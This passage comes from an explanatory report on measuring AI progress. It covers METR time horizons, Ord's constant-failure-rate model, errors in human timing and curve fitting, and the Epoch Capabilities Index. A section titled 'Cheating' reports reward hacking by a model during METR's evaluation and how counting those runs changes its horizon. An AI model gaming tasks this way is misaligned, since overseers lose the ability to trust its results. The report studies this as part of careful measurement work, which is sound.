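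The size of the drop from the 50% horizon to the 80% horizon depends on β. Raising the success rate from 50% to 80% raises the log-odds by 1.386, and each halving of the task's length raises them by β. With β = 0.6, that takes about 2.3 halvings, so the 80% horizon is about a fifth of the 50% horizon. It would be about 38% of the 50% horizon if β were 1, and about an eleventh if β were 0.4.

A low β means that length is a poor guide to whether a model will succeed. In METR's results for GPT-5, for example, the model always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. These lengths were close to GPT-5's 50% horizon at the time. If each run had been an independent coin toss, GPT-5 would have succeeded in all six runs on fewer than 2% of tasks. Something other than length must have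 made some of these tasks easy for GPT-5 and others impossible. The average success rate reaches 80% only for tasks so short that few of the impossible ones remain.

A threshold for dangerous capability has to specify how often an attempt must succeed. An attacker who can try again without being noticed might accept a 50% success rate. But repeated attempts help only with tasks on which the model sometimes succeeds, and GPT-5 failed every attempt at a third of the tasks near its time horizon. An attacker who would be caught after one failure needs a much higher success rate, and so can use the model only for shorter tasks.

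The choice of success rate has had little effect on the measured speed of progress. Kwa and colleagues found that the 80% horizon doubled every 204 days and the 50% horizon every 207.

### Ord's constant-failure-rate model

The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simpler explanation for the decline. In the model of Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, an AI agent has the same chance of failing during each minute that a person would need for the task. The idea comes from survival analysis, the branch of statistics that studies how long things last before they fail, and the mathematics is that of radioactive decay. If h is the 50% horizon, the chance of completing a task of length t is

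p = 2^(−t/h).

The 50% horizon is then the agent's half-life. Doubling a task's length always squares the probability of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing a one-day task has a 25% chance of completing a two-day task.

This pattern could arise if long tasks consist of many steps and a mistake at any step can end the attempt. That would suggest that agents are bad at recovering from mistakes. Failed runs provide some evidence for this, at least for older models. Kwa and colleagues examined 31 failures by a GPT-4 model from November 2023 and found that in 12 of them the model had kept repeating an action that didn't work. Only two of 32 failures by o1, a model from a year later, were of this kind. Half of o1's failures came from giving up too early.

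Ord's model has only one parameter, so the 50% horizon fixes all the others. The 80% horizon should be

ln(0.8)/ln(0.5) = 0.322

times as long. The 90% horizon should be about a seventh of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon about a seventieth. Ord judged by eye that his curve fitted METR's data roughly as well as METR's own two-parameter curve, and argued that the simpler one deserved the benefit of the doubt. He called the evidence merely suggestive and asked for a formal statistical comparison.

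Ord's ratio was close for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the data he used. The model's 50% horizon of 59 minutes implies an 80% horizon of 19 minutes, and METR measured 15. For GPT-5, *tdko's Shortform*, a LessWrong post (tdo, 2025), quotes METR's figures as 2 hours 17 minutes for the 50% horizon and 25 minutes for the 80% horizon, which Ord's ratio predicts would be 44 minutes.

Claude Opus 4.5 fits Ord's model much worse. METR first estimated its 50% horizon at 289 minutes, from which Ord's model predicts an 80% horizon of 93 minutes. METR's estimate was 27 minutes, so the ratio of the 80% horizon to the 50% horizon was 0.09 instead of the predicted 0.32. One contributor to a LessWrong discussion, *Bayesians are updating too much on AI capability speed*, thought the 50% figure was too high and preferred about 190 to 210 minutes, with 29 minutes at 80%. Those figures give a ratio of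 about 0.15, which is still less than half of what Ord's model predicts.

The error in the fit that METR corrected in March 2026 may have contributed to the mismatch, since regularisation tends to flatten a fitted curve, which widens the gap between the 50% and 80% horizons. For Claude Mythos Preview, which METR measured after the correction, Naam reads an 80% horizon of about four hours from METR's chart. The model's 50% horizon is at least 16 hours, so the ratio is at most about 0.25. The ratio hasn't shrunk steadily as models have improved, but it is below Ord's 0.32 for all four models.

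Ord mentions in a footnote that some tasks may be harder per minute than others, which could account for the shortfall. Suppose an agent has a half-life of 30 minutes on half of the tasks and 16 hours on the other half, and each group follows his model exactly. Across all the tasks, the agent's 50% horizon is about 111 minutes and its 80% horizon about 21, a ratio of 0.19. As tasks get longer, failures on the hard group soon bring the overall success rate below 80%, but successes on the easy group keep it near 50% for much longer. GPT-5's split between tasks it always passed and tasks it always failed is what one would expect from a more extreme mixture.

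A constant failure rate may therefore reasonably describe how agents fail on a given kind of task and still be a poor way to convert one published horizon into another. For an 80% horizon, METR's measured value is a better choice than a third of the 50% horizon, which would have been too high for every model tested here.

Little data exists to check either formula at higher success rates. For the model in the worked example, METR's equation gives a 99% horizon of 1.6 minutes, while Ord's gives 4.7 minutes. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because measuring them would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could badly distort the result.

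Ord also noticed that people's success rates fall more slowly than a constant failure rate would imply. In METR's data, people succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half. At a constant failure rate, they would succeed on only about 0.4% of 12-hour tasks, which are eight times as long, but they succeeded on more than 20%. People may be better than AI at catching their own mistakes. The pattern could also come from averaging people of different ability, just as averaging easy and hard tasks affects the results for AI.

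### What a horizon does not mean

A 40-hour horizon refers to tasks that would take a person 40 hours, not to an AI working by itself for that long. METR reports that AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they often write a program in one go and have less to look up. The 15.4 hours that GPT-6.2 Astra spent breaking into AISI's Zero Energy network was the model's own running time, so it can't be compared with a time horizon.

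A series of independent short tasks does not count as a long task. Solving a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems counts as a one-hour task, because a thousand people could each solve one. METR's long tasks are meant to be hard to divide this way. A typical one is debugging a complicated system, where each repair exposes a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones.

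The task lengths are also based on how long newcomers take. METR compares the people it times to a new employee or a freelance contractor, who has to learn things that an experienced colleague already knows. Kwa and colleagues measured the difference on a small set of real changes to METR's software. Contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code, and the AI agents' success rates matched what would be predicted from the contractors' times. If the same ratio applied to a 40-hour horizon, an experienced maintainer could do the work in about two to eight hours.

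The horizon is also based mainly on tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR has found similar exponential growth in other fields, but the horizons differ in length. Across all economically valuable work, it expects them to differ by several orders of magnitude, so a model could have a horizon of days in one field and minutes in another.

Even an eight-hour horizon in every field wouldn't mean that AI could do every job with an eight-hour day. Lee points out that tasks at work are often connected, that their goals can change along the way, and that people may disagree about whether someone has done them well. METR's tasks, by contrast, have clear instructions and an automatic score. Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks on 16 features that make real work messy, such as a changing environment or limited resources. Models did worse on the messier tasks than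 on tidier ones of the same length, but improved at a similar pace on both.

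## Checking how far a time-horizon figure can be trusted

METR's January 2026 table gives Claude Opus 4.5 a time horizon of 5 hours 20 minutes, but this figure is less exact than it looks. METR's earlier estimate for the same model was 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Thomas Kwa, the original study's lead author, wrote in the METR post *Clarifying limitations of time horizon* (2026) that he had no idea whether the true value was 3.5 hours or 6.5.

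How much an error in time-horizon figures matters depends on how they are used. An error that multiplies every model's horizon by the same factor moves the whole trend line up or down but doesn't change its slope, so the estimated doubling time stays the same. It does affect forecasts of when models will reach a given horizon. If every horizon is measured at twice its true length and horizons double every four months, the forecast date will be four months too early. An error that grows with task length does more harm because it also changes the slope.

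### Human times

METR had no valid measured time for 29% of the tasks in Time Horizon 1.1 and used an expert's estimate instead, according to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026), a reanalysis by two statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley. The measured times are noisy too. METR estimated in *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) that 80% of individual human attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of the expert estimates within a factor of four.

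These errors probably inflate the horizons of the best models. The longest tasks on the list include a disproportionate number whose times came out too high by chance, so as a group they are probably shorter than they look. When METR capped every task at eight hours, recent models' 50% horizons fell by 10–15%. METR also added extra noise to the task lengths, measured how much the horizons rose, and extrapolated back to zero noise. This cut Claude Opus 4.6's horizon from about 12 hours to 7 hours 38 minutes. But the method is shaky, and METR couldn't rule out a reduction anywhere from 0 to 60%.

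METR ignores failed human attempts when it sets a task's length, which can have the opposite effect and make horizons too short. Someone who gives up after six hours, for example, would probably have needed more than six to finish. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a LessWrong post of 29 November, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that counting the failures raises horizons by 28–47%. METR left them out because testers often failed for reasons unrelated to the task's difficulty. If many of them just made mistakes when submitting an answer, counting the failures would raise horizons too much.

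ErnestScribbler also treated every human time as uncertain and carried that uncertainty through to the final results. This widened the confidence intervals on the horizons by 14%. If the human times were all too long or all too short by the usual difference between testers, horizons would move by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. That is about 1.2 doublings, or five months of progress if horizons double every four months. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation.

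AI wrote nearly all the code for this reanalysis, so an independent check would be welcome. The main result does agree with METR's own reasoning that even fairly large timing errors can't change the trend much, because the task lengths span a factor of roughly 10,000.

ErnestScribbler couldn't test for one bias without more data from METR. If the stronger testers took on the harder tasks, those tasks would look shorter than if the weaker testers had done them. Suppose this halved the recorded length of tasks around GPT-5's level but didn't affect those around GPT-4's level. METR's figures for the two models, 3.5 and 214 minutes, are 5.9 doublings apart over 29 months, or one doubling every 4.9 months. The corrected gap would be 6.9 doublings, or one every 4.2 months, which is faster progress than METR reported.

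In the METR post, Kwa passes on a related worry from METR's Tom Cunningham that a consistent error in the estimated times for the longer tasks could make the 2025 speed-up look larger or smaller than it was.

### The shape of the curve

In METR's formula, the log-odds of success fall by the same amount each time a task doubles in length, so the formula predicts almost certain success on very short tasks. But models occasionally fail tasks that ought to be trivial. A few such failures make the fitted curve shallower, which raises the 50% horizon and lowers the 80% horizon.

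Under the present method, failing easy tasks can lengthen a model's 50% horizon, the headline figure. METR altered Claude Opus 4.6's results so that the model passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. Although the altered results were strictly better than the real ones, the 50% horizon dropped from 12 hours to nine. The 80% horizon nearly doubled, to more than two hours.

The regularisation mistake that METR corrected in March 2026 also made the curves too shallow. The correction lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% and tended to raise those of the weakest models, so the trend line became slightly less steep.

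METR then tried about ten other ways to fit the curve. For recent models, the reasonable alternatives cut 50% horizons by up to 35% and raised 80% horizons by up to 100%. A simple version that gives every model the same slope β best predicted results on tasks left out of the fitting. The exponential trend doesn't seem to depend on the choice of curve, as a commenter on the LessWrong post *how to game the metr plot* pointed out, but the horizon estimate for any single model does.

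Nguyen and Fithian questioned a more basic assumption, that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. They refitted METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI models with the equation

log(p/(1−p)) = α − β·f(log2(t)).

Each of the 26 AIs has its own α, but they all share β and the function f. The function is a *spline*, a smooth curve made of joined pieces. It can bend to fit the data but can never slope downwards, so a longer task never counts as easier than a shorter one. METR's formula is the special case in which f is a straight line. Because all the AIs share f, it can be used to convert the time a task takes a human into its difficulty for AI.

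The spline is close to straight for most task lengths, but it is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, which means tasks at the two ends of that range are about equally hard for AI. A model that completes three-minute tasks half the time therefore needs only a little more ability to complete 30-minute tasks half the time. Going from 30 minutes to five hours is also a tenfold rise and takes up the same space on METR's chart, but difficulty climbs throughout that range, so the model has to improve much more. Equal ratios between horizons therefore don't always represent equal gains in ability.

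The new method predicted results on held-back tasks better than the common-slope version of METR's formula did on all 12 of Nguyen and Fithian's measures. Most of the gain came from models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, largely from the GPT-4 era. Some of these models' revised horizons fall outside METR's original confidence intervals. The old and new curves nearly coincide for the strongest models.

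Surprisingly, the new method supports METR's trend line, even though it revises the horizons themselves. It also gives each AI an ability score, α, which isn't measured in minutes. After Nguyen and Fithian rescaled these scores, the scores matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly, and more closely than the revised horizons did. METR's straight-line formula may have tracked general ability correctly and gone wrong only in converting it to minutes. This gives some reassurance about using the trend to judge how fast models are improving, but not about using a horizon to judge whether GPT-4 could do a ten-minute task.

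Nobody knows how ability converts into time horizon for tasks much longer than a day. With another flat stretch there, a small gain in ability could raise horizons from days to weeks. A steep stretch would make the trend appear to stall while models kept improving.

### Too few long tasks

METR's software computes a confidence interval by repeatedly drawing a random set of task families, tasks and attempts from the existing ones and refitting the curve. The interval covers the middle 95% of the fitted horizons. It stays fairly narrow as long as the model fails plenty of long tasks. Once the model passes most of them, some draws contain hardly any failures to limit the fitted horizon, so it can come out very long.

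*Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026) reports that, with its additional tasks, the upper limit for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. The improvement didn't last, because models caught up with the new tasks. Lee gives METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 as 5 to 66 hours, and METR's interval for Claude Mythos Preview was 8.5 to 55 hours. The ends of the Mythos interval are 2.7 doublings apart, which is eleven months of progress if the time horizon doubles every four months. Successive frontier models often come out only two or three months apart, so an interval this wide can't show which is ahead.

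Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing a single task could have moved the estimate for Opus 4.6, then 14.5 hours, to something like 8 or 20 hours. In METR's March analysis, leaving out the public tasks, about 15% of the total, cut the model's corrected horizon from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Almost all of the drop came from the five RE-Bench tasks still in the suite, on which the model did extremely well. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on any of the public tasks, and METR suspects that the model is just good at that kind of optimisation work.

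Running a model more often on the same tasks hardly makes its time-horizon figure more reliable. Nguyen and Fithian found that an AI's repeated attempts at a task all had the same result in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% if the attempts had been independent. After five attempts at a task, METR would therefore learn little from a sixth, and needs new tasks instead.

New long tasks are expensive. METR pays programmers at least $50 an hour, so timing one person on a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000. Lee also thinks many programmers would have to quit their jobs to take part. By using estimated lengths in its November 2026 suite, METR has in effect reduced the ceiling problem but made the human times more uncertain.

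### Cheating

When reviewers find a reward hack, METR must decide how to treat the run. For most models, this decision has made little difference to the headline time horizon. But for GPT-5.6 Sol, which METR evaluated in June 2026, the 50% horizon was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR counted the cheating.

The highest of these is about 24 times the lowest, a gap of 4.6 doublings, or a year and a half of progress at one doubling every four months. None of the modelling choices above changes the estimate nearly as much. The gap is so large because the curve is shallow. Suppose a model passes half of its runs at some task length if cheating counts as failure, and 80% if it counts as success. With a slope of β = 0.4, counting cheating as success makes the horizon about 11 times longer. The ceiling problem adds to the uncertainty. The longest tasks in Time Horizon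 1.1 take people about 30 hours, so 71 and 270 hours are both projections beyond anything METR tested.

No way of counting cheating runs is clearly right. Counting them all as failures probably understates what the model can do, since it might have solved some of those tasks honestly if the shortcut had been closed. Counting them as successes gives credit for the wrong skill. Excluding them could leave too easy a sample, because a model may well cheat most on the tasks it finds hardest. For judging whether a model can do useful work, counting them as failures seems best, as long as the reader treats the result as a likely underestimate. A reader worried about misbehaviour should also want to know how often the model cheated, which a time horizon doesn't measure.

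### Witkin on the tasks and the testers

Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that METR's benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether AI will soon replace knowledge workers. His first complaint is that the tasks are unrealistic. They rarely penalize a single mistake, they don't involve other people or AI agents, and their environment changes only when the model acts. On the messier half of the tasks in the original study, no model succeeded more than 30% of the time, and Witkin thinks this should have been the headline.

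METR concedes most of the premise. Witkin took his list of differences from METR's own paper. In a post for METR that answers critics generally, without naming Witkin, Kwa explains why the problem is hard to fix. AI companies can train models on anything that a program can score, so to avoid overstating real-world ability, METR would have to build automatically scored tasks more realistic than the ones the companies train on.

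METR can still cite the similar pace of improvement on messy and tidy tasks, but its newest tests give Witkin some support. In the November update, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Witkin's other main criticism concerns the human testers. METR recruited 140 engineers for HCAST, the largest of its task collections, mostly through its employees' professional networks. After discarding failed attempts, it had around three completion times per task. Witkin calls it unscientific to generalise from so few people from one social circle.

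He is right that these times don't represent software engineers in general, and METR doesn't claim they do. It describes the testers as skilled professionals, accepts that top engineers would be faster, and says consistency was what mattered. A consistent bias doesn't affect the doubling time, because testers who are all 30% too slow shift every horizon by the same proportion. But the doubling time could still be wrong if the mix of testers changes with task length, which ErnestScribbler couldn't rule out.

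Witkin also objects that METR paid its testers by the hour, which rewards slow work. But testers who succeeded also earned a bonus of half their hourly rate times the average completion time, and the fastest earned a further bonus of the full rate times that average. At $75 an hour and an average of four hours, a tester who finishes first in two hours earns $600, or $300 an hour, while one who succeeds in eight hours earns $750, or about $94 an hour. Working slowly therefore made financial sense only for testers who had no better use for their time or no hope of coming first. METR may have had some testers like that, but the incentive to work slowly is much weaker than hourly pay alone would suggest.

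The solutions to some tasks are public, and models may have memorised them. Witkin traced 35 of the 46 HCAST task families in the original suite and found that 11 had public solutions and another ten had public tasks. Reassuringly, when METR left out the public tasks, 50% horizons usually changed by only 5–10%, though Opus 4.6 was an exception. But METR counts only 28 of the 157 HCAST tasks in the newer suite as public, a smaller share than Witkin found, so its check may have missed some of the tasks that worry him.

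METR has found similar trends on other benchmarks, which would be good evidence if those benchmarks were independent. Witkin replied on Transformer that many of them rely on guesses about how long humans take, use equally unrealistic tasks, and are benchmarks that AI companies aggressively tune their models for. This seems a fair point, since agreement between measures that share the same flaws is weak confirmation. The agreement does make it unlikely, though, that the trend comes from a quirk of METR's own tasks.

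### Marcus on the 50% bar

When METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus responded to the excitement online in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*. He argues that generative AI's main weakness is unreliability, which a chart based on only 50% success doesn't address. There are no data at 95% or 99%. He adds that the tasks all concern software, and that Mythos Preview "broke" the chart only at the 50% level, since METR's tasks still left plenty of room at 80%.

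METR had accepted much of this four months earlier. Kwa warned in a post that a 50% horizon doesn't mean people can hand over all shorter tasks, and that some work is worth automating only at a success rate of 98% or more. Measuring a 99% horizon would take around 300 highly varied tasks for each range of lengths, more than METR has in its whole suite. If 2% of those tasks were broken, even a perfect model would score 98%, and METR would have to report a 99% horizon of zero.

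Marcus is right about what a time horizon means for someone deciding whether to rely on a model. His argument is weaker against the trend, because the 80% horizon has grown about as fast as the 50% horizon. METR calculates both horizons from the same two-parameter curve, though, which makes this evidence a little weaker. The 99% horizon could be growing more slowly, but no one has the data to check.

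People don't meet a 99% standard on these tasks either. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?*, a forum post, proposes using the human testers' success rates as the standard instead. The length of the longest task on which AI is more reliable than the testers doubled every 1.9 months, while the 50% horizon doubled every 6.8 months over the same period. METR gives little weight to the human success rates because the testers had poor incentives to finish long tasks, so this measure probably makes AI look better than it is. Still, the choice of standard can make progress look faster as well as slower.

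### Reading a new horizon figure

- **Find the success rate, the task suite and the date of the analysis.** Compare two models only if all three match, and don't mix values from before and after March 2026.
- **Read the interval before the estimate.** Divide its upper end by its lower end and count the doublings. If they amount to more progress than the time between two models' releases, the figures can't reliably rank those models.
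- **Compare the horizon with the longest tasks that people have actually completed under timing.** Near or beyond that length, the estimate depends on guessed task lengths and the shape of the curve.
- **Ask how the testers counted cheating.** If they give only one figure for a model that cheated often, look for the one that counts cheating as failure.
- **Check whether the argument needs the level or the slope.** An error of a factor of two in the level is normal and shifts a date by one doubling time. The doubling time has held up much better, except for the doubts about the longest tasks.
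- **Look at the work in question.** The figure carries over best to self-contained software tasks that a program can score, and a claim about any other kind of work needs its own evidence.

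## Combining many benchmarks into one index

Much of the evidence about other kinds of work comes from benchmarks that report a percentage score, and few of them stay useful for long. Tier 4 is the hardest part of FrontierMath, Epoch AI's collection of very hard mathematics problems. When Epoch launched Tier 4 in July 2025 with 50 problems, the best model scored about 5%, or two or three problems. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% and Epoch declared the tier saturated, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026).

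Those two scores come from slightly different versions of the test. Epoch's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026), published in June, has only 43 problems and is part of an update that addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. But corrections can hardly explain a rise of more than 90 percentage points. The tier was too hard for nearly every model at first, and within fourteen months it had become too easy for the best one.

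No single percentage score covers the whole period from GPT-2 to GPT-6 Astra. METR dealt with this by grading tasks according to how long they take humans. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) instead links many benchmarks through the models that were tested on more than one of them.

### Joining tests that overlap

*Item response theory* comes from educational testing, where it lets examiners compare students who sat different exams. It estimates the ability of the test-takers and the difficulty of the tests together, using nothing but the scores. For AI benchmarks the formula is

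p = σ(a(θ − b)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the benchmark's difficulty and p is the expected score. A model whose ability equals the difficulty should score 50%. The slope a determines how quickly the score changes as ability moves away from that point. Rearranging the formula gives a(θ − b) as the natural logarithm of the odds p/(1−p), so an analyst can calculate a model's ability from its score.

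Suppose model A has taken one test, model B has taken another, and model C has taken both. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume both tests have a slope of 1 and the easier test has a difficulty of 0.

- Model A scores 50% on the easy test, so its ability is 0.
- Model C scores 90% on the easy test. Its odds are 9 to 1, so its ability is ln(9) = 2.20.
- Model C scores 25% on the hard test, where its odds are 1 to 3. That test's difficulty must be 2.20 + ln(3) = 3.30.
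- Model B scores 75% on the hard test, so its ability is 3.30 + ln(3) = 4.39.

B is therefore about 4.4 units ahead of A. The formula also predicts that B would get 98.8% on the easy test and A would get 3.6% on the hard one, though neither score has been measured.

The comparison depends entirely on C. If C's developer had trained it on problems like those in the hard test, and C had scored 50% there instead of 25%, the hard test would look easier and B's lead would shrink to 3.3 units. A usable index needs many such links, so that one unusual model can't distort it much.

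The same formula shows why a saturated benchmark gives little information. With a slope of 1, an improvement that would raise one model's score from 50% to 71% would raise another's from 97.6% to only 99.0%, which is less than one extra correct answer on a 43-problem test.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Ho and colleagues at Epoch and Google DeepMind fitted this formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Testing every model on every benchmark would have produced 6,802 scores, so about four-fifths were missing. The researchers left out models with three or fewer scores because these shared too few benchmarks with the other models.

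The scores alone don't determine where the scale starts or how big its units are. Adding 10 to every ability and every difficulty changes no prediction, and neither does halving them all while doubling the slopes. Ho and colleagues therefore took WinoGrande, an older test of common-sense reading, and fixed its difficulty at 0 and its slope at 1. On this scale, GPT-4 scored 1.60, GPT-4.5 scored 2.09 and GPT-5 scored 2.65. The best models improved by about 0.55 units a year (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67), which is roughly the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. Their ability rose in a fairly straight line over time. This trend wasn't built into the method, since the formula contains neither dates nor training compute.

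The *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI) is the version that Epoch AI keeps up to date. It combines 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch's *Overview*. Epoch sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150, with no maximum score. The other values below come from two Epoch pages, *AI capabilities progress has sped up* and *GPT-6 Astra* (2026).

| Model | Released | ECI |
|---|---|---|
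| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 125.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2024 | 130 (by definition) |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.3 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 (by definition) |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 167 |

Using data to the end of 2025, Epoch estimated that the frontier had improved by about 15 points a year since April 2024. A later estimate, using data to September 2026, was 14 points a year since September 2024. The rise from GPT-4 to o1 was slower, at about nine points a year, but a statistical test is needed to tell whether the trend changed. Epoch refits the whole index whenever new results arrive, so values change slightly between editions, and a later table lists o1 at 142.7.

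These rates help explain why individual benchmarks saturate so quickly. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, with ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles. Both have a difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes are 0.08 and 0.21 respectively. A model needs about 35 more ECI points to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML, but only 13 on ARC-AGI. At 15 points a year, the frontier would cover that range in a little over two years on WeirdML and in under eleven months on ARC-AGI.

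Epoch has since changed how it fits the index. According to *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026), the new approach gives better-justified estimates of uncertainty. It produces a range of plausible values for each model, from which Epoch publishes the average and a 90% interval. A model now qualifies only if at least four of its scores fall between 10% and 90%, the range where scores are most informative about ability. GPT-5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet have no interval because Epoch sets their values by definition. Every other interval describes a model's position relative to those two, so the lack of an error bar on GPT-5 doesn't mean its ability is known exactly.

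Faults in the benchmarks carry over to the index. Epoch AI sees some evidence that makers of open-weight models tune them for well-known tests more aggressively than other developers do. If so, those models are further behind than their ECI suggests. Developers may also report only flattering results. Epoch tries to limit this by running some benchmarks itself and using independent leaderboards, which publish unflattering results too.

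A single number also hides what a model is good at. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and worse on GeoBench, which involves images. Google's Gemini models tended to show the reverse pattern. The problem gets worse when the comparison includes humans, because some benchmarks are trivial for humans but hard for AI, so they have no single difficulty. *A four-axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index*, a LessWrong post, addresses this by estimating four abilities for each test-taker instead of one.

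Epoch publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. The cyber index includes tests that the general one leaves out. It is probably the better index for anyone worried about hacking, because a specialised hacking model could be dangerous and still have an unremarkable general ECI.

METR now has its own index, the MCI, and Kinniment and colleagues explain how METR models it in an appendix to the November 2026 update. Whoever builds an index chooses its zero and unit, so an MCI value shouldn't be read as an ECI value without a conversion. Nguyen and Fithian calculated ability scores from METR's data, which shows that the same statistical methods work on single tasks as well as whole benchmarks. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic also keeps an internal index, which METR used when it investigated the company's pace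 of progress.

### From a straight line to an exponential

The ECI rises by roughly the same number of points each year, while METR's time horizon multiplies. The two trends are compatible if a fixed number of points corresponds to a doubling of the horizon. At five points per doubling, a model with index value I has a horizon of

h = h₀ · 2^((I − I₀)/5),

where h₀ and I₀ are the horizon and index value of some reference model. A year's gain of 15 points is then three doublings, so the horizon grows eightfold in a year and doubles every four months. At 14 points a year it grows about sevenfold and doubles every 4.3 months.

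The figure of five points goes back to the data behind the original index. Ho and colleagues took the models that also had a METR horizon and used about 60% of them to fit a line from ability to the logarithm of the horizon. They kept the rest to test it. The line was

horizon in minutes = e^(3.69·C − 4.58),

where C is ability on their original scale. Its R² was 0.85, which means that it accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon. For the 18 individual benchmarks with enough data, the median was 0.62.

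On this line, a doubling takes ln(2)/3.69, or 0.188 units. GPT-5 is 0.84 units above the first version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 0.68 above the second. The ECI sets the gap between GPT-5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 20 points, so a doubling equals 4.5 points if the first version is the anchor and 5.5 if the second is. When Epoch launched the index, its rule of thumb was about five points, and Naam gives the same figure for the 80% horizon.

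Ho and colleagues give slightly inconsistent figures for the implied doubling time, around five months in the main text and about four in a footnote. Their rate of 0.55 units a year corresponds to 4.1 months, and the confidence interval on that rate corresponds to a range of 3.4 to 5.0 months, before allowing for any error in the conversion.

GPT-6 Astra came out nearly a year after Ho and colleagues fitted their line, so we can use it to test the fit. It scored 17 points above GPT-5, which corresponds to 3.4 doublings of the time horizon, or a factor of 10.6. METR's January figure for GPT-5 was 3 hours 34 minutes, so the predicted horizon for GPT-6 Astra is 38 hours. Its reported horizon is about a work week.

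This agreement is encouraging, but it is probably closer than the data justify. The GPT-5 figure predates METR's March correction, and the lengths of the longest tasks behind the Astra figure are estimates. The prediction is also very sensitive to the number of points assumed per doubling. It would have been 68 hours with four points and 25 hours with six. The R² of 0.85 also makes the conversion look more reliable than it is, because two quantities that both rise steadily over time will correlate even if they have little to do with each other.

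The number of index points per doubling of time horizon may not be constant either. If Nguyen and Fithian are right that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are about equally hard for AI, a model should need few extra points to go from 2 minutes to 30, and more points for each doubling after that. Naam accepts the conversion rule as a description of benchmark results, but argues that the horizons it produces are far longer than the real research tasks models can do.

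### Does one point always mean the same amount?

Epoch calls the ECI linear, meaning that in theory a rise from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. That would make it an *interval scale*, on which a unit is the same size at every point, as with degrees Celsius. But there are serious arguments that no measure of AI ability is an interval scale. If so, whether progress is speeding up or slowing down may depend on which measure is used.

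Percentage scores don't measure progress in equal steps, because the last few points on a test may be much harder or much easier to gain than the first few. The ECI's steps are equal only if the logistic curve that Epoch assumes is right. On that curve, a rise from 50% to 75% counts as the same gain as a rise from 75% to 90%, because each triples the odds of success. No experiment established that these gains are equal. A somewhat different S-shaped curve could fit the scores about as well and would put different distances between the models.

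A change of units makes the point more strongly. Give each model a new score H = 2^(ECI/5), and convert each benchmark's difficulty D into B = 2^(D/5). The expected score on a benchmark with slope a becomes

p = H^k/(H^k + B^k), where k = 5a/ln(2).

Both versions predict the same scores, so no benchmark result could favour one over the other. Yet for the same models and tests, the ECI rises in a straight line, by 15 points a year, while H grows exponentially, multiplying by eight each year. To decide which better represents "AI capability", we would need a reason from outside the data to think one unit is more natural, and nobody has a good theory that provides one.

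People also design new benchmarks to suit current models. If models began to improve more slowly, but each new benchmark covered a narrower range of ability, small improvements could still produce big jumps in score. The slopes in the formula are meant to account for this, but they can do so only if every benchmark follows the same basic curve, shifted or stretched, and real benchmarks don't quite. Ho and colleagues note that guessing earns about 25% on a test with four options per question, and that faulty questions can keep even an excellent model below 100%. Epoch normalises scores before fitting, which may remove part of the problem.

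METR also chooses its tasks with current models in mind. So if the ECI and time horizon trends change slope at the same time, the cause could be a change in how people build tests.

Even so, relabelling the scale doesn't change how models rank, when they first passed a stated threshold, or lags measured in months, such as the one AISI estimated between open-weight and closed models. A projected date also stays the same if the forecaster converts the trend and the threshold together. For example, reaching four times today's horizon takes two doublings, or ten ECI points, and at 15 points a year that is eight months whichever unit the chart uses.

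Claims in a concrete unit are also safe if they are limited to that unit. If METR finds that the length of software task a model can complete has doubled, that doesn't imply the model has become twice as capable.

Claims that progress is accelerating depend the most on the choice of scale. A gradual upward bend on one scale can be a straight line on another, just as H grows exponentially while ECI grows linearly. Smooth rescaling can't create or remove an abrupt change, because it stretches the progress just before and just after the change by the same factor. If the pace doubles from one month to the next, the doubling appears on every such scale. However, a batch of new benchmarks arriving at the same time could create a break like that. Statistical tests for a speed-up look for such a break, though Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* warns that the measures on which it found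 one are concentrated in programming and mathematics.

### Costa's audit of the data

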